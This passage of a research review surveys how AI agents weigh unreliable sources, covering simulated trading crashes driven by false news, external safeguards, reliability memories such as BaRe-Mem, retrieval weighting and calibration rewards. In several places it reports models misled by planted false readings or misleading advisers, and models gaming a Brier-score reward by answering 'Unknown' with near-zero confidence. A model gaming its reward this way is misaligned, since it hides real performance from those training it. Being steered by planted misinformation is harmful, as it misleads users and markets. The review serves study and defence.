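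The halt and limits also helped when the news was true. After a real 8% fall in the stock's value, agents without safeguards pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With both safeguards, the price ended within 0.1% of that value. But a loss limit has to stop the agent from trading. When reaching the limit triggered a sale of the agent's shares instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits.

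The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the details of the simulation. The simulated market resembles the market for a thinly traded stock, and the agents all decided once every four minutes. When the interval varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did in 97%.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents doesn't average out their errors. If N agents have errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, their average error has variance

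(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In the paper's test of seven language models, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models tended to make more similar trades, but this finding rests on 21 pairs drawn from just seven models, so it is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest.

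Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which every agent saw the stock's true value and the same eight comments. With neutral comments, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always traded in the direction that moved the price towards the true value. When all eight comments instead said the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the share of trades in the right direction fell to 54% for Haiku, 42% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. When the models did all the trading, the gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the baseline.

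The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the errors may come from following instructions rather than from trusting a bad source. Still, an agent that counted the eight agreeing comments as one report would have had only one doubtful opinion to weigh against the displayed value.

### Readings, alarms and stored logs

False numbers can mislead an agent too. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena gave the GPT-4o mini agent false readings of technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices. The false readings changed 91% of its decisions to hold but only 12% of its decisions to buy, where the genuine readings in the prompt already supported buying. In a smaller test, false readings never changed GPT-4o's decision but changed GPT-5's 60% of the time, so a newer model isn't a dependable defence. It is safer to have an ordinary program take readings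 directly from the exchange or the instrument, and to have the agent treat numbers in a news feed as unverified claims.

A fixed rule that responds to readings also produces false alarms. The simulated market halted trading when the price fell by more than three times its usual variation within a minute. With 400 DeepSeek agents, this happened an average of 0.6 times per calm hour, or about four times in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. With 400 Gemini agents, it happened 2.4 times an hour, which would stop trading for more than two and a half hours a day. Raising the threshold to five times the usual variation cut these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour, and the halt still prevented most of the damage when combined with the loss and position limits.

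An agent's own records can also preserve a false report. Four of the seven trading systems with released code save information and reuse it without checking it. A hoax could therefore keep influencing trades after everyone else knew it was false. Wang and Saxena recommend storing doubtful items separately until they are confirmed, and replaying the day with clean data after an incident to see which decisions were affected.

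These tests measured trading, so their error rates don't carry over to an agent that watches servers or a cold store. A trading halt ends after ten minutes, while disconnecting a server cuts off its customers at once. But the idea of putting a limit outside the model does carry over. Wang and Saxena point out that hospital systems already block drug orders with a dose outside the permitted range. A similar limit could cap how many servers a security agent may disconnect without a person's approval, however convincing the alert looks.

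## Can a separate memory of past accuracy guide the model?

A language model can read a source's track record correctly and still answer without using it. To avoid this, a separate program can store the record and use it to choose which sources the model reads, weight their votes, or reduce how strongly a source's text affects the answer. The program can also update the record after every checked report without retraining the model.

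### How BaRe-Mem estimates who is right

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) adds a memory of past accuracy to a language model that can consult six other models. The main model answers each question alone, and the other six give their own answers. The system then checks the answers against the correct one and records in the memory which models were right.

The memory gives each answer a score:

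score = w_k · q + w_c · c + w₀

Here q is a list of numbers that the main model computes internally to represent the question, and c is a similar list for the content of the answer. Each adviser k has its own weights w_k, so one adviser can score well on arithmetic and badly on law. All the advisers share the constant w₀ and w_c, which picks up features common to correct answers.

The memory learns the weights by Bayesian linear regression. It counts a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and treats each outcome as the score plus random noise with a variance of 1. The weights start at zero, and each checked answer changes them by the gap between the outcome and the predicted score, multiplied by a Kalman gain that shrinks as evidence builds up.

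For a new answer, the regression gives a predicted score μ and a variance v, which measures how unsure the memory still is about the score. The probability that the answer is correct is

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no evidence, p is 50%. In the simplest case, with one adviser, one kind of question and a prior variance of 1, the estimate rises to 66% after one correct answer and 72% after two, then falls to 59% if the third is wrong.

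These probabilities stay too close to 50% at the extremes. In the simple case, an endless run of correct answers would raise the estimate only to 84%, and an endless run of errors would lower it only to 16%, because the formula always allows for the noise. In the experiments, advisers that were almost always wrong still got estimates of about 20%. That is good enough for ranking advisers, but an agent that turned 84% into a likelihood ratio on a two-way question would give even a perfect source a ratio of only about 5.

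The memory then adjusts the main model's *attention*, the mechanism that sets how strongly each piece of text the model has read influences what it writes next. BaRe-Mem multiplies the attention weight on an adviser's text by

(p / p_max)^γ

where p_max is the probability for the most reliable adviser and γ sets how severe the adjustment is. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If γ is 2 and the best adviser is at 80%, an adviser at 40% keeps a quarter of its original weight before rescaling.

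### When all the advisers are bad

This adjustment depends only on the advisers' accuracy relative to each other. If all six are 20% accurate, every ratio is 1, and the model receives all six unreliable answers at full strength.

BaRe-Mem therefore also decides whether to consult the advisers at all. It estimates how accurate the model would be if it did:

A = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

T is the probability for the most reliable adviser, and κ is the probability that the model's own answer is correct. ρ is the model's accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ is the accuracy it loses to bad advice. A second regression learns ρ and δ from earlier questions. The model consults if A is at least κ, and otherwise answers alone.

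Suppose ρ is 85% and δ is 20 percentage points. A model that is 65% likely to be right alone should consult if its best adviser is at 50% or above. For a model that is 80% likely to be right alone, that threshold rises to 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on six sets of questions about science, common sense, general knowledge, reasoning and language. They replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's percentage accuracy at each share of misleading answers.

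| Method | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Majority vote of advisers | 64.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Model reads advisers, no memory | 69.8 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Memory adjusts attention, model always consults | 75.6 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.7 |
| Full BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |

When the advice was good, nearly all the gain came from adjusting attention. When all of it was misleading, adjusting attention recovered only 4 points, and the option of answering alone added another 14. The full system sought advice on 90% of questions at first and 21% by the end. The other five main models also stayed slightly above their solo accuracy when all the advice was misleading.

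Bad advice did much less harm on easier sets of maths, coding and reading questions. Without the memory, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on these sets fell from 76.6% to 73.2%, still just above the 72.9% it scored alone.

Answering alone is a poor fallback for breaking news, because the model has no information of its own about the event. If κ is only 30% in the earlier example, the threshold for consulting drops to 27%. The rule would then send the agent to a source estimated to be wrong nearly three times out of four, because the agent's own guess would be worse. A news agent needs a third option: calling the claim unconfirmed and waiting.

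### Memories that forget

BaRe-Mem keeps every past outcome in its estimate, which suits advisers whose reliability doesn't change. In the simple case above, ten errors in a row after 100 correct answers lower the estimate only from 84% to 79%. A newsroom that had just lost its experienced staff, or an account that had just changed hands, would keep a rating close to its old one.

An earlier system by some of the same researchers does forget. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, give each adviser a table of numbers, M, and update it after every question:

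new M = γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here φ is a list of numbers representing the question, c is +1 if the adviser was right and −1 if it was wrong, and η sets the size of the update. γ is slightly below 1, so older outcomes count for less. An adviser's score on a new question is φᵀMφ, which is high if the adviser has recently been right on similar questions. The system can use the scores to pick an adviser before any of them answers, to weight their votes, or to shift the main model's internal state while it judges each answer.

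Feng and colleagues changed which adviser was reliable in a chosen share of the questions. With a 90% share, the memory raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 46% to 71%. Without the memory, this very small model kept favouring the same adviser. With a 50% share, the memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by two to four points. The researchers argue that the memory accurately reflected an ambiguous history. But an ambiguous history should have little effect on a model's own judgement, so the losses suggest that the memory influenced the models more than its evidence justified.

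On six benchmarks outside the training subjects, weighting votes by past accuracy gave the right answer about 61% of the time, only a modest gain over the 59% for a plain majority vote.

Σ-Mem keeps a second table of which advisers tend to be right or wrong together. The table is meant to stop the model from treating related advisers as independent, but it gives shared mistakes no more weight than shared correct answers, even though shared mistakes are the best clue to copying. It also subtracts the group's average from each outcome, so a question that every adviser gets wrong adds nothing to the table.

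### A planner that doubts its adviser

In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), an agent learns how good its adviser is without being told whether each piece of advice was right. The agent plays simple games in which it can't see everything, and the adviser recommends moves. The agent considers five possible levels of adviser quality, from 0 (random) to 10 (almost always the best move).

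Suppose three moves are worth 5, 4 and 3. An adviser of quality 0 recommends each a third of the time, while an adviser of quality 1 recommends them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the agent initially thinks the two qualities are equally likely and the adviser recommends the worst move, the probability that the adviser has quality 0 rises from 50% to 79%. The agent usually isn't sure which move is worst, so it updates its beliefs about the game and the adviser together. It stores them as one joint belief, which avoids the error of storing separate numbers for the claim and the source.

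One version of the agent assumes a 5% chance at every step that the adviser has moved to another level. If the agent is 90% sure of the adviser's level and gets no advice, its confidence in that level falls to 86% after one step and about 28% after 33.

In Tag, a game of chasing a target around a grid, an agent without advice scored −10.7 on average, where higher is better. With a poor adviser of quality 1, an agent that always followed the advice scored −13.7. The agent that learned the adviser's quality scored −8.0, as good as an agent that knew it from the start. So even poor advice helped when it was given the right weight. When the adviser got worse partway through, the version that allowed for change recovered much faster than the version that assumed a fixed adviser.

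Allowing for change hurt performance when the adviser stayed the same. In another test, the agent had to use up a move to ask for advice, and the adviser always gave random advice. The version that assumed a fixed adviser soon stopped asking, with 0.33 requests per game. The version that allowed for change kept checking whether the adviser had improved, made 5.75 requests per game and scored worse.

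An agent may also fail to learn how reliable a source is because it never consults it. In a game about collecting rocks, where each request for advice deducted a point, the learning agents never asked, even when the adviser was excellent, so they never found out how good it was. An agent that assumed from the start that the advice was good earned 11.8 points with this adviser, compared with 10.2 for one that never asked. Similarly, a news agent that reads only sources with a strong record could fail to learn whether a new outlet is reliable.

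The planner needs the value of every move in every situation, which is possible in a small game but not for the day's news. Its uniform 5% chance of change is also crude. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest tying changes to identifiable events, such as a new operator or new hardware. For a news source, the equivalent would be a new owner or a reported break-in.

### Choosing what the model reads

A retrieval system can use reliability earlier, when it decides which documents to fetch. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) have the model answer each question separately from each source's documents. A filter replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", and another program groups answers that mean the same thing. The system then takes a vote across the sources, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

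The RA-RAG system estimates reliability from agreement between sources on old questions. It alternates between voting on the answers and re-estimating the weights, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 26% and 32% gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, while a third, with an estimated reliability of 89%, gave November 2017. The weighted vote produced the correct answer, 2017.

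RA-RAG uses only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this gave 76.8% accuracy, while using all of them gave 78.0% but required about 116 times as much text. Taking the four most reliable sources without checking relevance gave only 68.9%.

The weighting formula can give unreliable sources too much weight on yes-or-no claims. A source with reliability r gets a weight of Nr − 1, where N is the number of possible answers. The system normally sets N to the number of sources. With nine sources, a source that is right half the time would get a weight of 3.5, about half the weight of one that is right 90% of the time. But being right half the time on yes-or-no claims is no better than guessing, so the weight should be zero, as it is when N is set to 2.

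In their 2025 version, Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on an X account that posts breaking news. They checked 244 of its posts by hand and found that 74% were true, while RA-RAG's estimate was 66%. RA-RAG's verdicts on individual posts were right 79.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 74% it would have scored by calling every post true. It did much better on the claims of two politicians, which other sources had covered more widely. The method is therefore more useful for building an account's record than for judging its latest post.

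After documents arrive, a system can still adjust how much the model attends to each one. In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) first look for the parts of the attention mechanism that spread misinformation. They block a false document in one part at a time and measure how much this lowers the model's probability of giving the false answer. In the parts where this has the largest effect, they then reduce attention to documents with low credibility scores.

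In a test of CrAM, which adjusts a model's attention according to each document's score, models received four genuine documents and one false one, with scores that correctly identified the false one. Llama2-13B answered 28% of trivia questions correctly without the scores, 23% with the scores in its prompt, and 60% with CrAM. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 37%, 54% and 64%. CrAM improved both models' accuracy, while putting the scores in the prompt improved only Llama3-8B's.

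CrAM also has the weakness of relative ranking, because it rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If three good documents score 8, 9 and 10, their scores become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the selected parts of the model give the first document no attention. If all three are bad, the least bad still gets full attention.

Another problem with adjusting attention is that it reduces the effect of everything a source supplies. If an unreliable account posts a genuine court document that the agent can check for itself, the agent should discount the account's own claims but read the document normally.

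CrAM's main test supplies the correct scores, and *ReliableRAG* (2026) also uses fixed scores in one of its two tests. Other recent systems estimate the scores. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) uses a few human ratings to estimate scores for a whole collection of documents. Its program searches for trust scores that match the ratings, are similar for documents that support each other or share a source, and add up to about 1 for documents that contradict each other.

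They also compared ways of using the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 28% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval. Adding the scores to the prompt raised this to 35%, using them to choose the documents raised it to 41%, and doing both raised it to 46%. Stronger models also improved, with GPT-5 gaining an average of 23 points across three sets of questions. Rating just 10% of the documents produced most of the improvement, and ratings still helped when 40% of them were wrong.

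However, the test made it easy to spread ratings between documents from the same source. On two of the three question sets, the researchers invented the sources and gave each one either only true documents or only false ones, so a rating for one document was strong evidence about the rest. With source links, 92% of the top five documents were true, compared with 79% without them and 51% for ordinary retrieval. Real outlets publish both true and false information, so source links would probably help less.

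### When outcomes arrive late or never

Most of these systems learn in tests where the correct answer is available straight after each question and the sources stay the same. But in news, a rumour may take months to confirm or disprove, and some are never resolved.

In BaRe-Mem's experiments, feedback on only about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, produced a clear gain. But each question could supply a verdict on all six advisers, whereas a checked news story provides evidence only about the outlets that covered it. A week-old account can't build up enough checked reports the way an established outlet can.

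Late verdicts are less of a problem for BaRe-Mem because the order of outcomes doesn't affect its final estimate. The agent only has to save its description of each report until the outcome is known. Σ-Mem would need to change because it treats every verdict as new, so a report from last year that someone confirmed today would count as much as one from this morning. Its records also fade until feedback arrives, so a source that covers slow-moving stories could lose its record before anyone checked its reports.

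A memory updated as each rumour resolves will also overestimate sources' accuracy at first, because true rumours tend to resolve sooner than false ones. The agent should wait until most of a batch of rumours has resolved before updating the memory.

An agent could avoid waiting by judging outcomes itself, but this is risky. BaRe-Mem can also choose which of several worker models should handle each part of a task. When the lead model decided whether to accept a worker's result, the system completed 12 to 14 percentage points fewer tasks than when the test's answer key decided. The memory learned from the answer key in both cases, and its estimates would have been worse if it had learned from the lead model's mistaken judgements.

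The same experiment shows how much tracking reliability by subject helps. When work was checked against the answer key, BaRe-Mem completed 9 to 11 percentage points more tasks than lead models that chose workers for themselves, but only 2 to 5 points more than a simple count of each worker's past successes. A simple count is therefore a good starting point, especially when there are too few outcomes to separate by subject. Σ-Mem improved results in 27 of 30 tests on subjects outside its training, but it kept receiving correct answers on those subjects during the tests. That is easier than judging a source with no record on a subject, such as a sports reporter posting about a bank failure for the first time.

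If a source has no recorded outcomes, an agent can estimate its reliability from the record of similar sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns each document a reliability score based on its type of source and multiplies the document's relevance score by it. In a small test on 120 health documents, where the bad documents could be identified by source type, this method retrieved fewer of them. The agent should then deliberately read some new sources, since it can't correct a poor starting estimate for a source it never reads.

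### Who checks the record?

A separate memory is easier to correct than a trained model. BaRe-Mem's estimates depend on sums over all past outcomes, so an agent can remove one outcome exactly by subtracting its contribution. If the agent learns that hackers wrote a false post on a news agency's account, it can delete that error from the agency's record and get the same estimates as if it had never recorded the error.

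The memory is harder to inspect. A person can ask BaRe-Mem for an adviser's estimated reliability on a given question, but the weights behind that estimate refer to the main model's internal numbers and mean little to a human. If the developer switches models, those numbers change and the memory has to start again. Adjusting attention also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models as a service don't usually offer. It is safer to keep a plain log of who reported what, when, and what proved true, and to calculate any other record from it.

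Sources also have an interest in who controls the record of their accuracy. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) store reliability scores on a public ledger that no single company runs. When a user marks an answer right or wrong, the system raises or lowers the scores of the sources that contributed to it. Anyone can trace a score change to the question that caused it. Each update costs one to three US cents.

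The researchers tested the system with six sources that ranged from fully accurate to fully corrupted. When all six covered the same documents, the system raised a small model's accuracy from 31% to 43% after 500 questions, close to the 44% achieved with only clean sources. Accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% when each source had different documents, partly because the most reliable source often lacked the relevant one.

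The scores also favor sources that publish more reports. If every report counts equally, a source that is right in 600 of 1,000 reports gains 200 points, while one that is right in 95 of 100 gains 90. Dividing each score by the number of reports would fix this, and a beta-binomial estimate could be used for sources with few reports.

A public ledger doesn't show whether the users' verdicts are correct. A group of users could lower a rival outlet's score by marking its true reports as false, and every entry would still look valid. An auditor would have to recheck a random sample of the verdicts, and sources would need a way to contest the ones they think are wrong.

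## What training rewards teach a model to discount unreliable sources?

A separate memory can store a source's track record, but the model still has to use that record. Developers can train the model to do so by rewarding its outputs. The simplest reward is one point for each correct final answer.

A reward for correct yes-or-no answers doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If a report raises a claim's probability from 2% to 25%, the best answer is still "no", so a model that ignores the report gets the same reward as one that weighs it perfectly. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model found the answer, so a model that never checks a source's record loses nothing if it can usually answer correctly some other way.

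*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle game to measure how a reward for winning affects a model's confidence. A key opens a normal chest four times in five, but 5% of chests have changed and open only with a hammer. After the key has failed twice, there is a 57% chance that the chest has changed. Small models that had learned from a Bayesian player's games chose the hammer 56% of the time at that point, and 77% of the time after training with the reward. After a single failure, when the chance of a change is 21%, training lowered their rate from 22% to 10%. The models won more often, but how often they chose the hammer no longer matched the probability that the chest had changed.

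### Judging the sources before reading their answers

Zhou and colleagues showed that models trained on correct answers can ignore track records. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on maths and coding questions. Each prompt listed two other agents' answers to five earlier questions, then their answers to the new one. One agent was always right and the other always wrong.

The models had learned little from the agents' histories. At test time, the researchers swapped the agents' roles on the new question, so the agent with the perfect history was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done far worse, but accuracy changed by between −5 and +3 percentage points when the prompt included the agents' reasoning, and by between −11 and +8 when it included only their answers.

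When both agents were wrong, accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points. In training, one of the two answers had always been right, so the models could succeed by picking whichever looked better without working out their own.

The remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task in two:

1. The model reads only the agents' histories, summarises them and names the most trustworthy agent. It earns a reward for naming the right one.
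2. The model reads that summary, the new question and the agents' new answers, but not the original histories. It earns a reward for a correct final answer.

Hiding the new question during the first step is essential. When the researchers added the naming reward to a one-step version, accuracy fell by 4 to 20 points because the model learned to guess the reliable agent from the new answers. With two steps and both rewards, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 73% to 81% on maths and from 76% to 89% on coding. When the model could also read the agents' reasoning, its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 100% on both tasks.

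A harder test used four agents, one always right and three arguing for wrong answers. Qwen 3-4B answered 82% of general questions correctly, compared with 70% for a version trained without the agents' histories. This time, swapping the agents' roles lowered accuracy from 82% to 63%, so the model was using those histories.

It is less clear how much the rewards contributed. Without any training, Qwen 3-4B scored 84% using the same two steps. Qwen 3-8B benefited from training, rising from 70% to 83%. The test had only 90 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

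Relying on a source's track record also makes a model more likely to err when a usually reliable source is wrong. On 40 science questions where all four agents were wrong, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% without the agents' histories but 35% with the two-step method. Its score rose to 55% when it had to work out its own answer first.

The histories covered only two to eight questions, and no agent became more or less reliable partway through a history. The reward for naming the best source is also the same whether that source is right 95% or 55% of the time, so it teaches a model to rank sources but not how much to believe them.

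### Rewarding the right probability

A proper scoring rule rewards the size of a belief as well as its direction. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the evidence warrants a probability p and the model says q, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

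The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. The second is the cost of saying the wrong number.

For the outlet whose scoop raised a claim's probability from 2% to 25%, a model that says 25% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.19. A model that believes the scoop and says 90% has an expected penalty of 0.61, and one that dismisses it and stays at 2% has an expected penalty of 0.24.

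Credulity, though, is penalised by 0.42 more than the honest answer and distrust by only 0.05 more, so a model has a much weaker incentive to correct its distrust. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, reduces the ratio between these extra penalties, which become 1.19 and 0.43. Its drawback is that a forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinite penalty.

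A different problem arises when the model chooses the answer as well as its confidence in it. An honest 25% confidence in a difficult answer has an expected Brier penalty of 0.19, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence has no penalty. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that a model trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained this way was almost perfectly calibrated but solved fewer than 2% of its maths problems.

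Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the most probable answer and stating its true confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used the same fix, which cut "Unknown" answers to about 4%. A model can't answer "Unknown" when it must give a probability for a fixed yes-or-no claim, such as whether a government will suspend a tariff, so the Brier score alone is enough there.

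Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from which they had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for an answer. When they rewarded only correctness, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. When they rewarded both correctness and calibrated confidence, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was about the same (62%, compared with 63%). On six other sets of questions, the combined reward produced a gap of 21 points, compared with 46 for correctness alone. The model had learned to recognise missing evidence, but the experiment didn't test whether it could recognise an unreliable source.

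A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can undermine a good scoring rule. The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides the scores by their spread within the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can change which probability the training favours.

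Suppose a claim has a 25% chance of being true and the model's forecasts cluster around that number. Their Brier scores differ three times as much when the claim proves true as when it proves false, so dividing by the spread of the scores shrinks the training updates from true claims three times as much. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then pushes the forecasts towards 10%, and pushes them lower still as they fall, so the model learns to dismiss reports that deserve some belief. In their experiments, removing the division improved the probabilities without significantly changing how often the model's top choice was right.

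Ranking forecasts can have a similar effect. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model on pairs of its own forecasts, preferring whichever was closer to the outcome. For an event with a 25% chance, the lower forecast is preferred three times out of four, even if both are below 25%.

### Training on questions with known outcomes

Prediction markets supply thousands of real questions with dated outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gave models news articles from before each prediction date and trained them on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. Its best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 and beat much larger models of the time.

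In that work, the researchers chose the articles beforehand. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, instead had the model search for its own evidence on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Filters removed pages that could reveal the outcome. Training cut the average gap between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies from 18.5 to 12.8 points, and its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

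The model's Brier score was 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those that traders considered nearly settled. Even so, better calibration hadn't made the model a useful judge of evidence on these questions.

Scoring forecasts by their outcomes can reward poor use of evidence. In one example, a question dated June 2026, a trained model had to predict whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. It searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and found an article from August 2024 about the coming election. It gave a probability of 20%, no meeting took place, and the forecast got an excellent Brier score of 0.04. A model that had found current reports of negotiations and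 said 40% would have scored worse.

Luck of this kind averages out over many questions, but training then needs more data. Ye and colleagues get more training data from each event by scoring forecasts made on several dates before the outcome. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. On new events, its Brier score was 0.626, compared with 0.668 for training on one date per event and 0.731 without training. (This version of the score adds the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so the figures are higher than in the single-outcome version.) Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, when there is usually the least evidence.

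To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave the trained and untrained versions the same articles. The trained version scored about 0.06 better. It also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so only the remaining 0.025 or so reflects better use of what it read. The experiment doesn't show how much of that came from weighing sources.

### When outcomes are late, missing or lucky

Training on old questions avoids the wait for outcomes, but the model must not already know what happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions instead. Each evening it collects questions that should resolve the next day, and the following evening it looks up the outcomes and updates the model. It discards any question whose outcome it can't retrieve.

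For rumours, discarding unresolved questions would train the model to trust sources too much, because true rumours usually resolve sooner than false ones. Developers could wait until nearly all the questions in a batch have resolved, or give more weight to the kinds of outcome that are less likely to be known by the deadline. None of the forecasting studies tested these remedies on rumours.

Another approach is to reward good research before the outcome is known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model, GLM-5.2, to grade each stage of an agent's research, scoring the search, evidence, reasoning, probability and notes. The evidence score covers source reliability, relevance and the treatment of unverified or repeated reports. Fabricating a fact earns −1, regardless of the other scores.

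After this training, the agent's Brier score on one set of live questions improved from 0.192 to 0.151. On 126 Polymarket questions it improved from 0.162 to 0.147, still behind the market's 0.134. Source reliability and the handling of unverified reports make up only a small part of the grade, and the researchers didn't test training without them.

In 150 research attempts on 30 questions, attempts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without. This supports grading the process directly, because outcomes are a noisy guide to it, but it could also mean that some of the errors didn't matter. A grader can also be wrong, and one that judges reliability by an outlet's fame will train the agent to do the same.

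### Learning from demonstrations

Developers can also show a model good answers to imitate instead of scoring its attempts. The true outcome isn't necessarily the best answer to show. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. One version learned from the user's true choices, and the other from a Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes.

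The version that imitated the program agreed with it on 84% of new recommendations, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. An untrained model was near the chance level of one in three. A true choice can depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so the model can't always work it out. The program's recommendation reflects what the evidence supports so far.

The same method could teach source weighting, although these studies didn't test that. A simulation could create sources with known error rates and calculate the correct probability after each report. For the scoop that warrants 25%, the model would learn to say 25% whether or not the claim proved true. Because these labels are calculated, they wouldn't be affected by chance outcomes, and training wouldn't have to wait for claims to be confirmed or refuted.

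But the model would also copy the program's assumptions. A program that treats copied headlines as independent would teach the model to assign a 91% probability to a claim that should get 9%. The puzzle experiment suggests that a later reward for correct choices could undo what the model had learned about probabilities, so any further training should use a scoring rule.

An earlier method used labels instead of track records. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as having high, medium or low credibility and trained models on about 15,000 examples whose explanations referred to these labels. They tested the models on multiple-choice news questions, with real articles labelled high and invented ones labelled low. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 32% when it was given the labels without this training, while a Mistral model trained to use them scored 61%.

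The training labels were based on how well a document matched the question, so the models learned a general habit of following labels. In the news test, following the labels was always right. With real outlets, a model must also learn that a low-rated source is sometimes correct, and three broad labels give it little information about how often.

Training a model only to resist bad information can also make it reject good information. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. They then trained models to prefer the replies that led to more correct answers. One version trained only on cases where it should have resisted persuasion, another only on cases where it should have accepted it, and a third on equal numbers of both.

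An opponent arguing for false answers persuaded the original Llama-3.1-70B 61% of the time. The rate was 15% after training only to resist persuasion, 86% after training only to accept it, and 23% after balanced training. However, the resist-only model also rejected correct arguments. When half of the arguments were correct, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%.

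The balanced models decided mainly by comparing how plausible the two answers seemed. This works much better for trivia, where a model often has some relevant knowledge, than for breaking news. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't test applying the same balance to sources' records, which would mean training on equal numbers of cases where a report should change the model's answer and cases where it shouldn't.

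### What the training data should contain

If the training data use real outlets, a model can earn its reward by learning which names are usually right. It would then be unable to judge a new source, and would keep trusting a famous outlet that had become less accurate. Invented names that change from one example to the next remove this shortcut, because only the track record shown in the prompt predicts who is right. Guan tested models with fictional informants for the same reason.

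Training on ordinary documents may also lead models to trust those that look more reliable, a possibility raised in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023). But *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that when models were trained on documents containing false facts, the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had little effect on whether the models believed the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat. Developers therefore can't count on a model to learn to weight sources by reliability from documents alone, and it may learn to trust a technical style instead.

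*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that separates the source from the wording. It would pair each question with a verified update, a plausible false one and insufficient evidence, and vary the date and provenance without changing the possible answers. These examples would also make good training data, because a model that saw only true updates could learn to accept anything in the prompt. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested already followed hints too readily.

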